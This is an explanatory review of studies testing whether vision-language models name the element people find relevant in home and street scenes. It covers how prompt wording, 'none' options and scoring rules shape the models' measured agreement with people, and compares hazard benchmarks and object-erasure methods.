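# Whether vision-language models pick out what people find relevant in a scene, and how prompts change their choice

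## What counts as relevant in a picture, and what a prompt contains

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about them and discuss them. Some uses also require the model to choose the one thing that matters among dozens of visible things. For example, a household robot that finds a woman who has slipped in the bathroom should report the woman rather than describe the tiles. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, asked people and models the same question about pictures of home life. They suggest that a model able to tell everyday events from situations that need special attention could be the first part of a system for quick help in an emergency. Whether a model chooses as people do depends on the model, on its prompt (the text and images a user supplies)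 and on which people it is compared with, since people often disagree with one another.

Different measures of relevance can pick out different objects in the same picture. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2025) gives an introductory example, not one of its test images, in which someone is changing the batteries of a television remote control. The scene also contains a piece of blue paper and a pair of sunglasses. The blue paper has the highest salience, which is how strongly something draws the eye through contrast, size, position or content such as faces. The sunglasses rank highest when people judge how meaningful small patches of the photograph are. But viewers describe the picture as someone replacing the batteries of a remote control. Erasing the remote changes the description a good deal, while erasing the blue paper or the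 sunglasses hardly changes it.

Studies in this area measure four different quantities, often under similar names. The first is salience, or how strongly something draws the eye, which researchers usually compute from the image. The second is where people look, which an eye tracker records as fixations, brief pauses of the eye on one spot. The third is what people mention in captions, descriptions and lists of objects. The fourth is what people say matters when asked. The relevant element is the object, person or event that a viewer judges to matter most, whether or not it draws the eye.

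In most photographs the four coincide. Murlidaran and Eckstein point out that photographers tend to put the important person or object in the centre and make it conspicuous, so in most image collections the critical object is often also the most salient. A model that names this object might have used contrast, position or the meaning of the scene, and we can't determine which from its score alone.

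### Looking and understanding

To separate the quantities, Murlidaran and Eckstein staged 18 pairs of photographs. The pictures in each pair look almost the same, but a moved or swapped object or a different posture changes what is happening. In one pair, a projector is central to the first picture and clothes are central to the second, but a standard salience model makes nearly the same prediction for both. The researchers erased objects one at a time, collected new descriptions, and had other people rate how similar these were to the original descriptions. They defined the critical object as the one whose removal changed the descriptions most.

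Four groups of 50 people then viewed the pictures. One group was told to look freely, and the others were told to describe the scene, search for an object or count objects. Free viewers looked at the critical objects more often than at the objects the salience model ranked highest, a large difference of 1.41 standard deviations. Their gaze maps correlated at 0.54 with those of people describing the scene, 0.42 with those of people counting and 0.32 with those of people searching. So people with no task look at a scene much as they do when describing it, and a specific task shifts their gaze elsewhere. The preference for critical over irrelevant objects took about three fixations to appear.

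In a second experiment, two groups of 15 people held their gaze for half a second on either a critical or an irrelevant object. Those who looked at the critical object gave descriptions closer to the ones people write with unlimited time. This suggests that looking at the critical object helps people understand the scene, and is not only a result of having understood it.

The researchers left fixations on people out of the main analyses because people were central in every pair. When they included these fixations, a person was the most critical element in 28 of the 36 pictures. Being critical to the description is also different from being relevant. A viewer might describe a picture as a man cooking dinner but, if asked what matters in it, name the toddler reaching for the pan. Erasing objects measures only how much they contribute to the description, so finding out what viewers think matters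 requires asking them directly.

To collect patch ratings like those behind the sunglasses example, researchers cut a photograph into small overlapping patches and have people rate each patch out of context. They then combine the ratings into a "meaning map". Critics have argued that these maps do not capture whether an object fits its scene, and that they predict fixations no better than DeepGaze II, a neural network trained on human eye movements. Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021) reply in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes* that neither point shows that the maps lack meaning, and that the maps show how meaning is spread across a scene, as they were designed to do. They may well be right, but local meaning is still a poor guide to relevance. A patch showing sunglasses is easy to recognise, but nothing inside the patch shows that the sunglasses have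 no part in the story.

### What people mention

In computer vision, Spain and Perona's *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* (2008) defined an object's importance in an image as the probability that a viewer mentions it first. Spain and Perona had 25 people list ten objects in each of 97 photographs from Stephen Shore's American travel pictures. Two people's lists for the same photograph shared only about two thirds of their objects, and the order differed greatly from person to person.

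Twenty-five first mentions are too few to estimate the importance of anything but the top few objects, so Spain and Perona used the whole lists. They modelled a viewer as someone drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Each ball stands for an object $i$, its size $\pi_i$ is the object's importance, and the sizes add up to one. The probability that object $w_n$ comes next, after $n-1$ others, is

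$$P(w_n \mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1}) = \frac{\pi_{w_n}}{1-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\pi_{w_i}}$$

Suppose a dog has importance 0.5, a rug 0.3 and a lamp 0.2. A viewer who has already named the dog names the rug next with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

The model fitted many photographs well but failed on many that had one strong central object, because 10 to 30% of viewers never mentioned that object. Spain and Perona think some people find it too obvious to list. They fixed the model by letting a viewer discard the first ball drawn without naming its object. This fix is a guess about how viewers think, but the omission itself is a problem for inferring relevance from descriptions, since a viewer may leave something out because it is trivial or because it is obvious.

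When Spain and Perona predicted an object's importance from measurements of the image, the most useful single feature was the object's distance from the centre of the picture. Ranking objects by total salience did much better than chance, but worse than the prediction that combined features. Spain's later thesis, *Modeling and Predicting Object Attention in Natural Scenes*, concludes that position and size are informative but a popular salience measure is not. Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, also treat what people mention when describing an image as a proxy for importance. They consider composition, the category of the object or scene, and how likely the object is to appear in that kind of scene.

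What people mention also depends on what they are asked. Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, had crowd workers say where each of 1,000 pictures was taken. An ordinary caption for one picture describes a baseball player getting ready to swing, while the answer to the "where" question names a baseball field and doesn't mention the player.

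### Stable differences between people

Some of the disagreement is noise, since the same person might answer differently tomorrow, but a good part of it reflects consistent differences between people. De Haas and colleagues, in *Individual differences in visual salience vary along semantic dimensions* (2019), tracked the eyes of more than 100 adults looking freely at complex scenes. Some people fixated certain kinds of content more than twice as often as others. The differences held across images and over time, and they appeared even in the first fixation on a picture, which researchers commonly attribute to the image alone.

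Linka and de Haas (2020), in *OSIEshort*, repeated the study with 103 people and 700 images. One person spent 28% of their fixation time on faces and another spent 53%, while the share for text ranged from 8% to 21%. The share of time each person spent on faces in one half of the images correlated at 0.96 with their share in the other half, which makes this tendency among the most stable in this literature.

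These habits carry over into what people say. Kollenda, Reher and de Haas (2025), in *Individual gaze predicts individual scene descriptions*, showed people 100 scenes for three seconds each and had them briefly describe each one. Pairs of people who looked at similar things tended to write similar descriptions, with a correlation of 0.33 for whole descriptions and 0.42 for the nouns. One participant referred to text seven times as often as another, while references to people varied only by a factor of 1.65. The researchers' fullest statistical model, which used only gaze, explained only about 18% of the variation in how far two people's nouns differed. Most participants were female German university students, and a more mixed group might well differ more.

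Culture is a more contested source of difference. Masuda and Nisbett argued that East Asians attend to the whole field and the relations among objects, while Westerners concentrate on the salient objects. In 2006 they tested this by having people spot changes in either the main objects or the background. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, found that the effect depends on the task. They showed students in Canada and Japan short animations of fish moving over a seabed. When the students only had to watch, the two groups divided their gaze in the same way. When new groups knew they would have to describe each film afterwards, the Canadians spent more time than the Japanese looking at the fish and less looking at the background, although both groups still looked mostly at the fish. On average, the Canadians mentioned the fish in 4.9 of eight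 opening sentences and the background in 2.7, while the Japanese mentioned the fish in 3.1 and the background in 4.6.

In a larger replication, *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017) fixed their plan in advance and retested three well-known findings, including change detection. They found relatively little evidence of robust differences. Their Asian participants were students living in the United States, which may have narrowed the gap, and the study did not test scene description. By contrast, *Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders*, which tracked the eye movements of 242 people from Czechia, Ghana, Taiwan and two parts of Turkey in virtual reality, found more holistic gaze in the Eastern groups. Taiwan differed most from the rest. The evidence that culture affects what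 people choose to describe looks firmer than the evidence that it affects what draws their attention. What people describe is also more relevant for comparisons with a model that answers in words.

### The human agreement ceiling

Studies that compare models with people usually need one target per image. A common choice is the consensus answer, the one most participants gave. The model's score is then the share of images on which it matches the consensus. How good that score is depends on the human agreement ceiling, which is how well people do on the same measure.

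Abbo and Belpaeme report how 14 people responded to a picture in which a dog has thrown up on a carpet at night. Five commented on the dog's health, three named the dog, two named the stain, two said nothing was relevant, and two remarked on the quality or framing of the image. The consensus answer is that the dog is sick, but a participant chosen at random has only a 36% chance of matching it. A model that scored 36% on a set of pictures like this one would be doing as well as the average participant, even though its score would look like a failure.

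"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word here because a model can exceed it. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 100% against the consensus, while people average 36%. If each answer is instead scored by whether it matches another individual's, the human figure is 18%, because there are 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs of different participants and the two agree in 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 + 2×1 + 2×1 = 32 of them. Under this rule, even the best possible answer matches only 36% of people. A model's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the human figure calculated under the same rule.

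How researchers group the answers matters just as much. Someone who wrote "the dog" may have meant the sick dog, as Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge. If the two answers count as one, eight people agree and the 36% becomes 57%. The target also depends on very few people. If one of the five had written "the dog" instead, the top two answers would have tied at four each.

Eye-tracking studies have a similar problem. In Murlidaran and Eckstein's data, the gaze maps of separate groups of free viewers correlated at only about 0.45 when fixations on people were excluded. Correlations tend to rise with group size because averaging over more viewers smooths out individual differences. The correlation between free viewing and describing, for example, rose from 0.40 with groups of 12 to 0.54 with groups of 25. A model's gaze score should therefore be compared with a human correlation from groups of a similar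 size.

Vision scientists often call such a limit a "noise ceiling". De Haas and colleagues object that much of this supposed noise is stable differences between observers. If they are right, a single consensus answer leaves out these differences, and a model given information about a particular viewer could predict that person better than the average of everyone else does.

### How a vision-language model produces an answer

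LLaVA, a family of models that anyone can run on their own machines, is a convenient example because its design is public. An image encoder called CLIP, trained beforehand on pictures paired with text, turns the photograph into visual features, each a list of numbers. A trained projection matrix $W$ then converts each feature $v$ into a vector $h = Wv$, which has the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. The language model receives the picture as a sequence of these vectors, not as pixels, alongside the vectors for the words of the prompt.

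From there it writes as any language model does. It gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called the sampling temperature, $T$, controls how much chance enters the draw. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidates for the first word of an answer, "dog", "carpet" and "none", have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "dog" approaches 100%. Abbo and Belpaeme used a temperature of 1 as a compromise between repeatable results and varied wording.

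At that setting, three runs on the same picture would all begin with "dog" only about 29% of the time in this example, so one answer from a model is a sample, much like one participant's answer. But running a model 14 times is no substitute for asking 14 people, because repeated runs all draw on the same set of probabilities, while people bring their own lasting habits.

The model generates its answer from the probabilities of successive words, given both the image and the prompt, so changing the prompt can change which element the model names even when the picture stays the same. This procedure does not require a separate step in which the model ranks the objects by importance.

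### The parts of a prompt

A prompt for a vision-language model contains at least an image and some text. The text can include a system instruction, which comes before the conversation and tells the model its role or how to do the task. It can be a completion-style prompt, which gives the start of a text for the model to continue, or a dialogue prompt, which is set out as user and assistant turns with the markers the model saw in training. It can also include worked examples, shown before the real question. Here is one request about the remote-control photograph in each form.

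| Form | What the model receives with the photograph |
|---|---|
| User question | "What matters most in this picture?" |
| Question with a "none" option | "What matters most in this picture? If nothing does, reply 'none'." |
| System instruction and question | First "You advise a household robot. Name one thing, in a few words.", then the user question |
| Completion-style prompt | "The thing that matters most in this picture is" |
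| Dialogue prompt | A marker that opens the user's turn, the photograph, the user question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Examples in the prompt | A photograph of a smoking pan with the answer "the pan", one of a tidy shelf with the answer "none", then the remote-control photograph and the user question |

A prompt can combine these forms. A dialogue prompt, for example, may include a system instruction, two examples and a "none" option, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected the model's choice. Their order can also affect the choice, since a model of this type reads its input from start to finish.

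Small differences in a prompt's form can change its meaning. The completion-style prompt in the table presupposes that something in the picture matters, so "none" would be an odd way to finish the sentence, while the "none" option invites that reply. The examples show the model how long an answer should be, but they also suggest that relevant things are hazards. The choice of verb also affects the meaning. "What stands out?" asks about salience, "Describe this picture" shows what the model mentions, and "What needs attention?" asks for the relevant element and suggests urgency.

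A system instruction can also change what the right answer is. For someone told to check the room for dangers to a toddler, the loose batteries matter more than the remote control. People adjust to instructions too, as did the viewers who had to count objects and the students who had to describe the fish. So when a model names something else under a new prompt, it may have answered a different question. A researcher who rewords the question for the model has to give people the new wording too, or the study will compare the model's answer to one question with the consensus answer to another.

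## Asking people and models what needs attention in home scenes

Abbo and Belpaeme asked 14 people and five vision-language models an open question about relevance and compared their answers for each picture. Their study, published in January 2025, is the best-known direct test of whether such models pick out what people find relevant. All five models scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the study is small, and its scores do not separate cases where a model chose a different element than people did from cases where it declined to choose.

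### The scenes and the question

The researchers generated 12 pictures of home life with diffusion models, a type of image generator, because some of the events would have been hard to stage with actors. They designed ten to touch on viewers' values. The other two, a cat asleep in the sun and a woman eating in front of the television, were controls with nothing sensitive in them.

The volunteers saw the pictures in random order and wrote down the relevant element of each, if they found one. They had no time limit, so that they would give considered answers. All 14 were researchers or university professors, their average age was 29, and half were Belgian, so the consensus reflects a fairly narrow group.

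Their 168 answers fell into four kinds. An object answer names something in the picture, such as "the dog". A situation answer shows some grasp of what is going on, such as "the dog is sick". The rest were "none" and comments on the quality or framing of the image. The researchers normalised the wording by hand and, where two answers tied for the consensus, chose one at random. They published totals for each kind rather than a label for each picture, but those totals and their discussion imply the labels in the last column here.

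| Scene | Consensus answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Dog vomiting on a carpet | The dog is sick | Situation |
| Child drawing on a bedroom wall | The child is writing on the wall | Situation |
| Child crying alone | The child is in distress | Situation |
| Man crying in the shower | The man is very sad | Situation |
| Wilted plant in a living room | The plant is dying | Situation |
| Pot boiling over | The boiling water looks dangerous | Situation |
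| Man smoking near a child | The man, his expression | Object |
| Woman taking medicines | The table is covered in medicines | Object |
| Woman who has slipped in the bathroom | The woman, her position | Object |
| Cat asleep in the sun (control) | The cat napping in the sun | Object |
| Woman eating by the television (control) | A woman is eating | Object |
| Family sitting apart, all on their phones | The images are deformed | Image quality |

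Some of these answers surprised the researchers. They meant the family scene to show people ignoring one another, but the most common response was that the generator had distorted the picture. "None" was not the consensus for any picture, not even the controls.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and four versions of LLaVA 1.6: one with 34 billion parameters, two built on the language model Vicuna (7 and 13 billion), and one built on Mistral (7 billion). The prompt began "Identify what is the element that needs attention in this image." To prevent false alarms, Abbo and Belpaeme added a second sentence, "If nothing is relevant answer with 'none'." They settled on this wording after trying it on one of the pictures, because they wanted the models to name an element rather than describe the room.

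The two sentences differ slightly in meaning. A cat asleep in the sun may well be the relevant element of its picture, but it doesn't need any attention, so a model that took the first sentence literally would answer "none". Abbo and Belpaeme state that the annotators had the same formulation, but they describe the human task as identifying the relevant element and do not mention attention.

Each model answered three times per picture at a temperature of 1, which gave 36 answers per model and 180 in all. The researchers limited each answer to 100 tokens, kept only its first sentence, and judged by hand whether it matched the consensus. This favours models that say what needs attention in their first sentence. An answer that began by describing the bathroom and mentioned the crying man in its second sentence would have counted as a mismatch.

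### The scores

LLaVA 34B matched the consensus most often, scoring 0.42. Vicuna 7B scored 0.36, GPT-4o and Vicuna 13B both scored 0.33, and the Mistral version scored 0.14. Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that the models are not aligned with the annotators but see potential for improvement.

To check whether the models really differed, they used Cochran's Q, a test for comparing several yes-or-no scores on the same items. Suppose there are $k$ models, model $j$ gets $C_j$ answers right, $R_i$ models are right on item $i$, and there are $N$ right answers in total. Then

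$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left(k\sum_j C_j^2 - N^2\right)}{kN - \sum_i R_i^2}$$

Q grows as the models' totals move apart, and it depends only on the items that some models get right and others get wrong. Here the p-value was 0.077. If the five models were equally good, a spread at least this wide would turn up in about 8 of every 100 such studies, which is more than the usual limit of 5. The published ranking could therefore be due to chance in these pictures and runs. But 12 pictures give the test little power to detect a real difference, so it doesn't show that the models are equally good either.

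A bigger gap in the study is that it doesn't report how well a typical person would score against the human consensus. Abbo and Belpaeme treat a score below 0.5 as low, but people might not reach 0.5 either. They published the full spread of human answers only for the picture of the sick dog, where the consensus came from just 5 of the 14 annotators. If the other pictures divided people as much, LLaVA 34B's 0.42 would beat the average annotator's 0.36. If 12 of 14 people agreed on most of them, every model would be far behind. This could be settled with all 168 human answers, but not with the published consensus answers alone.

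### What counted as a mismatch

Of the 180 model answers, 123 did not match. The researchers sorted these by percentage, and the percentages convert to whole numbers of answers.

The largest group is 44 answers that named the wrong object, or named an object when people had described a situation. In the worst case, a model shown the picture of the man crying in the shower replied about the importance of keeping the bathroom clean. Another 36 answers were "none" for pictures in which most people had found something. Six were comments on the image or garbled text.

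It is odd to count the other 37 as failures. In 17, a model answered "none" to a control picture, which is the answer the researchers designed the controls to elicit and call the more desirable outcome. In the remaining 20, a model described a situation when most people had only identified an object. For the woman on the bathroom floor, most annotators named her or her position, while most models expressed concern for her health. In a few cases, models mentioned things that most annotators did not: that the man was smoking near a child, or that the woman with the medicines looked confused or might need watching in case of an overdose.

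The people did not necessarily overlook what the models described. An annotator who wrote "the woman, her position" about a person lying on a bathroom floor had probably noticed that she fell, and may have thought the danger too obvious to spell out. But "the woman may be hurt" scored zero, even though it is clearly the better answer for a household robot that has to raise an alarm.

### Recalculating the scores without "none"

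"None" was never the consensus answer, so a model could not score by giving it. Models that used the option often therefore lost more than models that ignored it. Abbo and Belpaeme break down each model's answers by kind, as percentages of 36, so the counts can be recovered. The last three columns below are recalculated from that breakdown and are not in their paper.

| Model | Published score | "None" answers | Right when it gave any other answer | Score if "none" is right for the controls |
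|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 34B | 0.42 | 0 of 36 (0%) | 15 of 36 (42%) | 42% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.36 | 3 of 36 (8%) | 13 of 33 (39%) | 36–39% |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 47–50% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.33 | 11 of 36 (31%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 44–47% |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 24 of 36 (67%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 28–31% |

Without the "none" answers, GPT-4o moves from joint third to first in the ranking, LLaVA 34B drops from first to a tie with Mistral, and Vicuna 7B falls from second to last. LLaVA 34B led the published ranking partly because it never answered "none", which could not score.

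These figures are no more certain than the originals. Even if GPT-4o's 21 answers other than "none" were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 57% would run from about 37% to 75%, which includes the scores of all the other models. Leaving out "none" also favors a model that gives that answer for the pictures it finds hard. Someone building an alarm has good reason to count "none" as an error when the picture shows a boiling pot, because the detector has missed it.

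The last column avoids this problem by accepting "none" only for the controls. It gives a range because the published figures don't determine the exact counts. Each model gave six answers to the two controls, and the breakdown shows the maximum number that could have been "none": 0 for LLaVA 34B, 1 for Vicuna 7B, 6 for GPT-4o, 5 for Vicuna 13B and 6 for Mistral. These maximums add up to 18 and the actual total was 17, so exactly one model was one answer below its maximum. GPT-4o therefore answered "none" to the controls at least five times out of six.

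So the "none" option partly worked as intended. Across all five models, it made up 17 of 30 answers to the controls (57%) and 36 of 150 answers to the other pictures (24%). But the models differed widely in how often they used it. For the smoking man, the woman with the medicines and the fallen woman, the same reasoning shows that Mistral answered "none" in six or seven of its nine answers, and GPT-4o in at most one. GPT-4o instead described the situation in at least six of its nine answers, and all of these counted as mismatches because people had named an object.

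GPT-4o answered "none" 6 times out of 18 on the six pictures where people agreed on a situation, such as the sick dog and the crying child. It also answered "none" all three times for the family on their phones. But models had little chance of scoring a match on that picture, because a match required a complaint about the image quality, and only one of the 15 answers contained one.

### One prompt, and a later robot

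Abbo and Belpaeme asked every model the same single question, adapted only to the format each model required. They describe completion and dialogue formats, system instructions and examples, but varied none of them. They left out a system instruction because the Mistral version of LLaVA does not officially support one. They expected that a more detailed prompt or a system instruction could only improve the other models' performance.

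Their own results give some reason to doubt this. The "none" option is itself an added instruction, and in 36 of the 123 mismatches a model chose it where people saw something relevant. Without a run that omits the option, nobody can tell how many of those answers it caused, or whether the models would otherwise have named the right element. The researchers also suggest asking for "the element of concern considering the possible values at play", but did not test that wording.

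The same group (Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme, 2026) later connected GPT-4o to a small wheeled robot that played the part of a vacuum cleaner in a real living room, in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*. The robot turned on the spot and took ten pictures. GPT-4o listed the key elements, with a focus on people, pets and activities, and then decided whether to clean. This time the prompt included a system instruction to act as a "value-aware vacuum cleaner" and respect the homeowner's values.

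When someone was watching a film, GPT-4o put off cleaning because of the noise. When the same person was looking at a phone, it started cleaning because using a phone doesn't require silence. With a dog moving about nearby, it held off cleaning for the animal's safety and noted that the noise might frighten it. These are sensible choices, made from real images taken at an awkward height. But Abbo and colleagues only observed the system and didn't ask people what they would have noticed or decided, so we can't tell from the demonstration whether the system instruction brought GPT-4o closer to human judgement. They also tried adding examples to the prompt but dropped them because longer prompts slowed the robot down.

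### How far people agree on the same questions

Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, measured agreement among people using a fixed questionnaire instead of an open question. Twelve Montreal residents from seven community organisations completed 230 forms about 100 street scenes, half photographs and half realistic generated images. The form's 30 items ranged from vegetation and seating to the overall impression. Seven models available in 2025 filled in the same form.

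Claude Sonnet came closest to the human consensus, with an average of 0.31 across the items, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 0.16. Models generally scored higher on items where people agreed more, as would be expected if low scores are partly due to disagreement among the people themselves. There were exceptions, such as economic activities, where people agreed well but the models did only moderately.

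For the overall impression of a street, people most often chose "accessible" and "comfortable", while several models chose "not applicable" far more often than people did. On items that allowed several labels, Mushkani gave no credit for matching answers of "not applicable", to avoid inflating agreement. This rule is reasonable, but like the home study's scoring, it lowers the score of a cautious model.

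The models did slightly worse on the generated images than on the photographs. If the same holds for home scenes, generated pictures explain only a little of the low scores that Abbo and Belpaeme found. Mushkani's human benchmark is also weak, since only one to three people judged each image. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of human agreement for single-choice items, corrects for chance agreement, but the models' accuracy does not. Alpha therefore cannot serve as an upper limit on accuracy, though the two can be compared across items.

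High agreement between people and models can be misleading, as low agreement can. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and models answered yes or no to the question "Is this image interesting?" Their answers agreed closely, but almost every image got a yes. A model that answered yes to every image would have agreed with people nearly as often. A score for naming the relevant element has a similar weakness if most pictures contain one obvious subject.

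### When the question is about danger

Several newer studies test models on hazards. They bear less directly on relevance, because the right answer depends on a definition of danger or a list of planted hazards rather than on what viewers name. The annotators who didn't mention the smoke around the child would have done badly on such a test. Still, these studies show which way models err, and they use newer models and, in some cases, real photographs.

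*Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) asked 17 models to label 200 generated pictures as "dangerous" or "safe". The pictures formed 100 pairs, each with an emergency and a harmless lookalike, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a class practising on a mannequin. The models caught 70 to 100% of the real emergencies (recall), but only 51 to 72% of their "dangerous" verdicts were correct (precision). Individual models called 31 to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous, and all 17 made this mistake on the same seven scenes.

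GPT-4o identified 98 of the 100 emergencies, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 54 of the 100 safe scenes. In the home study, the same model answered "none" to 42% of the questions. The two studies used different questions, answer options and pictures, and Choi and colleagues chose safe scenes that look alarming, so the comparison can't show which of these factors explains the different results. It does show that GPT-4o's frequent "none" answers don't reflect a general tendency to treat scenes as safe.

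The researchers repeated the test with four of the models on 25 pairs of real photographs. Recall was 88 to 100% and precision 57 to 68%, much the same as before, so the false alarms were not specific to generated images. In most of the errors, the models had recognised the objects correctly but exaggerated the risk.

Part of the exaggeration may come from confusing the unusual with the dangerous. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) had models judge 610 generated pictures separately for anomalies, which are things out of place, and hazards, which are things that could cause immediate harm. When the prompt gave definitions but no examples, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the hazards, but 31% of its hazard verdicts were wrong. On pictures from the earlier emergency test, one common error was misreading the context, such as mistaking ketchup on a person for blood.

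Asking what "needs attention" doesn't specify whether to look for something unusual or something dangerous. People named both a child drawing on a wall, which is unusual but harmless, and a pot boiling over, which is ordinary but dangerous. Indukuri and colleagues labelled the pictures themselves, discussed disagreements and discarded the pictures on which they could not agree. This gives less ambiguous reference answers than the home study's, but it also removes the scenes where people's judgements of relevance differ most.

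Models tend to miss hazards when they have to find them on their own. In *HomeSafeBench*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) placed models in simulated homes, where they could walk, turn and report what they found. The best model in the current version of the test, which includes models from 2026, is Seed-2.0-Pro. It scored 34.7% on F1, which combines precision and recall, while a person who did 50 of the 1,000 tasks scored 98.0%. GPT-5.5 found 57% of the objects someone might trip over but only 15% of the dangers to children, such as knives within reach.

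Some of this gap arises because models look in too few places. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and walked very little, and a model cannot report a knife it never sees. These results are therefore only loosely comparable with those from a single photograph, where everything is already in view. In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to ordinary photographs, mixing real pictures of homes with generated images, panoramas and videos. They found 22 models inadequate at identifying hazards. GPT-4o drafted the answer key and people then audited it, so the key records which hazards the auditors accepted rather than which ones viewers would have named first.

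A model that usually stays silent can seem to have good judgement if silence is correct in enough of the test cases. In *MindHelper* (2026), models had to decide when to step in and help someone. Most scored between 87% and 100% for keeping quiet when no help was needed, but none scored above about 12% for intervening. OneThinker and Qwen3-VL-8B were almost perfect at keeping quiet and scored zero on intervention. Mistral's 24 "none" answers in the home study look similar. It gave five or six of them for the two controls, where "none" was a sensible reply, but the other 18 or 19 were for pictures designed to touch on viewers' values.

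A model that always names something can fail just as badly. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tests whether models can name the main type of hazard in 500 road scenes from Bangladesh. The most accurate of three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right 38.2% of the time. Answering "rickshaws and similar light vehicles" every time would have scored 41%, because they were the main hazard in 205 scenes. The model gave that answer for 426 scenes. These vehicles are easy to see, and the model named them even when the main hazard was a pedestrian's behaviour, a damaged road or a large vehicle blocking the view.

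## What people and models mention when they describe a scene

The model that answered "rickshaws" for most of the Bangladeshi road scenes may have named whatever was large and easy to see. Researchers can check whether models do this more generally by using scene descriptions, which don't require anyone to define a hazard or decide what "none" means. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) compared descriptions by 227 people and 19 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also measured how well people's descriptions of the same pictures matched one another, which the home study by Abbo and Belpaeme did not.

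### Erasing one object at a time

An object matters to a description if the description changes once the object is gone. Murlidaran and Eckstein used this idea on their staged photographs, and Wen and colleagues automated most of the procedure. Their method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can't inspect.

The researchers started with the 700 pictures that Linka and de Haas had used to track people's gaze. GPT-4o listed the objects in each picture twice, leaving out background such as sky and ground, and then merged the two lists. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlined each object. The researchers joined neighbouring outlines with the same label, so that a heart made of candles counted as one object. They dropped any object that covered more than 30% of the picture, because image editors tend to fill a hole that large with invented content.

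The image editor Nano Banana 2 then painted out one object at a time. Two people checked each edited picture, and the researchers reviewed any that either of them flagged. They kept scenes with three to six good edits, which left 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions.

Each model wrote five descriptions of every original and edited picture, and about ten people described each picture. No participant saw two versions of the same scene, because anyone who had seen the original would know what was missing. The instruction began "Make your best guess of what might be happening in this scene" and asked for one sentence that left out objects that don't help in understanding the scene. This comes closer than "describe this picture" to asking for the relevant element, because the writer has to choose what to mention.

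The last step measures how far the meaning moved. A sentence-embedding model called Jasper turns each description into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Let $d_1,\dots,d_N$ be the descriptions of the original picture, $d'_1,\dots,d'_N$ the descriptions of the picture without object $o$, and $E$ the embedding. The similarity of two descriptions $a$ and $b$, and the object's score, are then

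$$s(a,b)=\frac{E(a)\cdot E(b)}{\lVert E(a)\rVert\,\lVert E(b)\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{CSS}(o)=1-\frac{s(d_1,d'_1)+s(d_1,d'_2)+\dots+s(d_N,d'_N)}{N^2}$$

The counterfactual semantic saliency (CSS) score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of descriptions, one from each side. Five descriptions per side make 25 pairs. Despite the word "saliency", the score measures how much a description depends on an object, not how strongly the object draws the eye.

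In an example with invented numbers, a man is lighting the candles on a cake in a room with a big red sofa, and two people describe each version of the picture. When the cake is missing, the four similarities between old and new descriptions are 0.62, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.54, with a mean of 0.60, so the cake scores 0.40. When the sofa is missing, the similarities are 0.93, 0.89, 0.95 and 0.91, with a mean of 0.92, so the sofa scores 0.08. The cake is therefore the critical object. The sofa scores above zero because two people rarely write the same sentence even about the same picture, so only the differences between objects' scores in a scene are informative.

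Suppose a model uses the balloons and party hats to describe the scene as "a birthday party" with or without the cake. Its mean similarity might be 0.93 after the cake is removed and 0.90 after the sofa is removed, because without the sofa it writes "hall" instead of "living room". The scores are then 0.07 for the cake and 0.10 for the sofa, so the sofa becomes the model's critical object. The method counts a mismatch, even though the model correctly identified the party.

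Something similar happened in one of the real scenes, which contained a fishing rod and a larger white bird. Without the rod, people wrote about a pile of rubbish instead of fishing equipment. The critical object for each of the 19 models differed from the one for people. Wen and colleagues note that models could often infer the missing object from what was left, and sometimes described it as if it were still there. A low score can therefore mean that the model ignored the object, which is a difference in what it treats as important, but it can also mean that the model guessed the object's presence from the surroundings or hallucinated it.

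### How close the models came

The main result is how often a model's top-scoring object in a scene was also people's top-scoring object. To compare models with people fairly, the researchers set the target for each picture using about five people's descriptions. The top-scoring object from the remaining people's descriptions matched the target in 73% of scenes. The models' top-scoring objects, based on five descriptions from each model, matched it in 57% to 65%.

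These figures look better than the scores below 0.5 in the home study, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Averaged over scenes with three to six erased objects, a random choice among those objects would be right about 25% of the time. The weakest model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between random choice and human agreement, and the strongest closed about five sixths.

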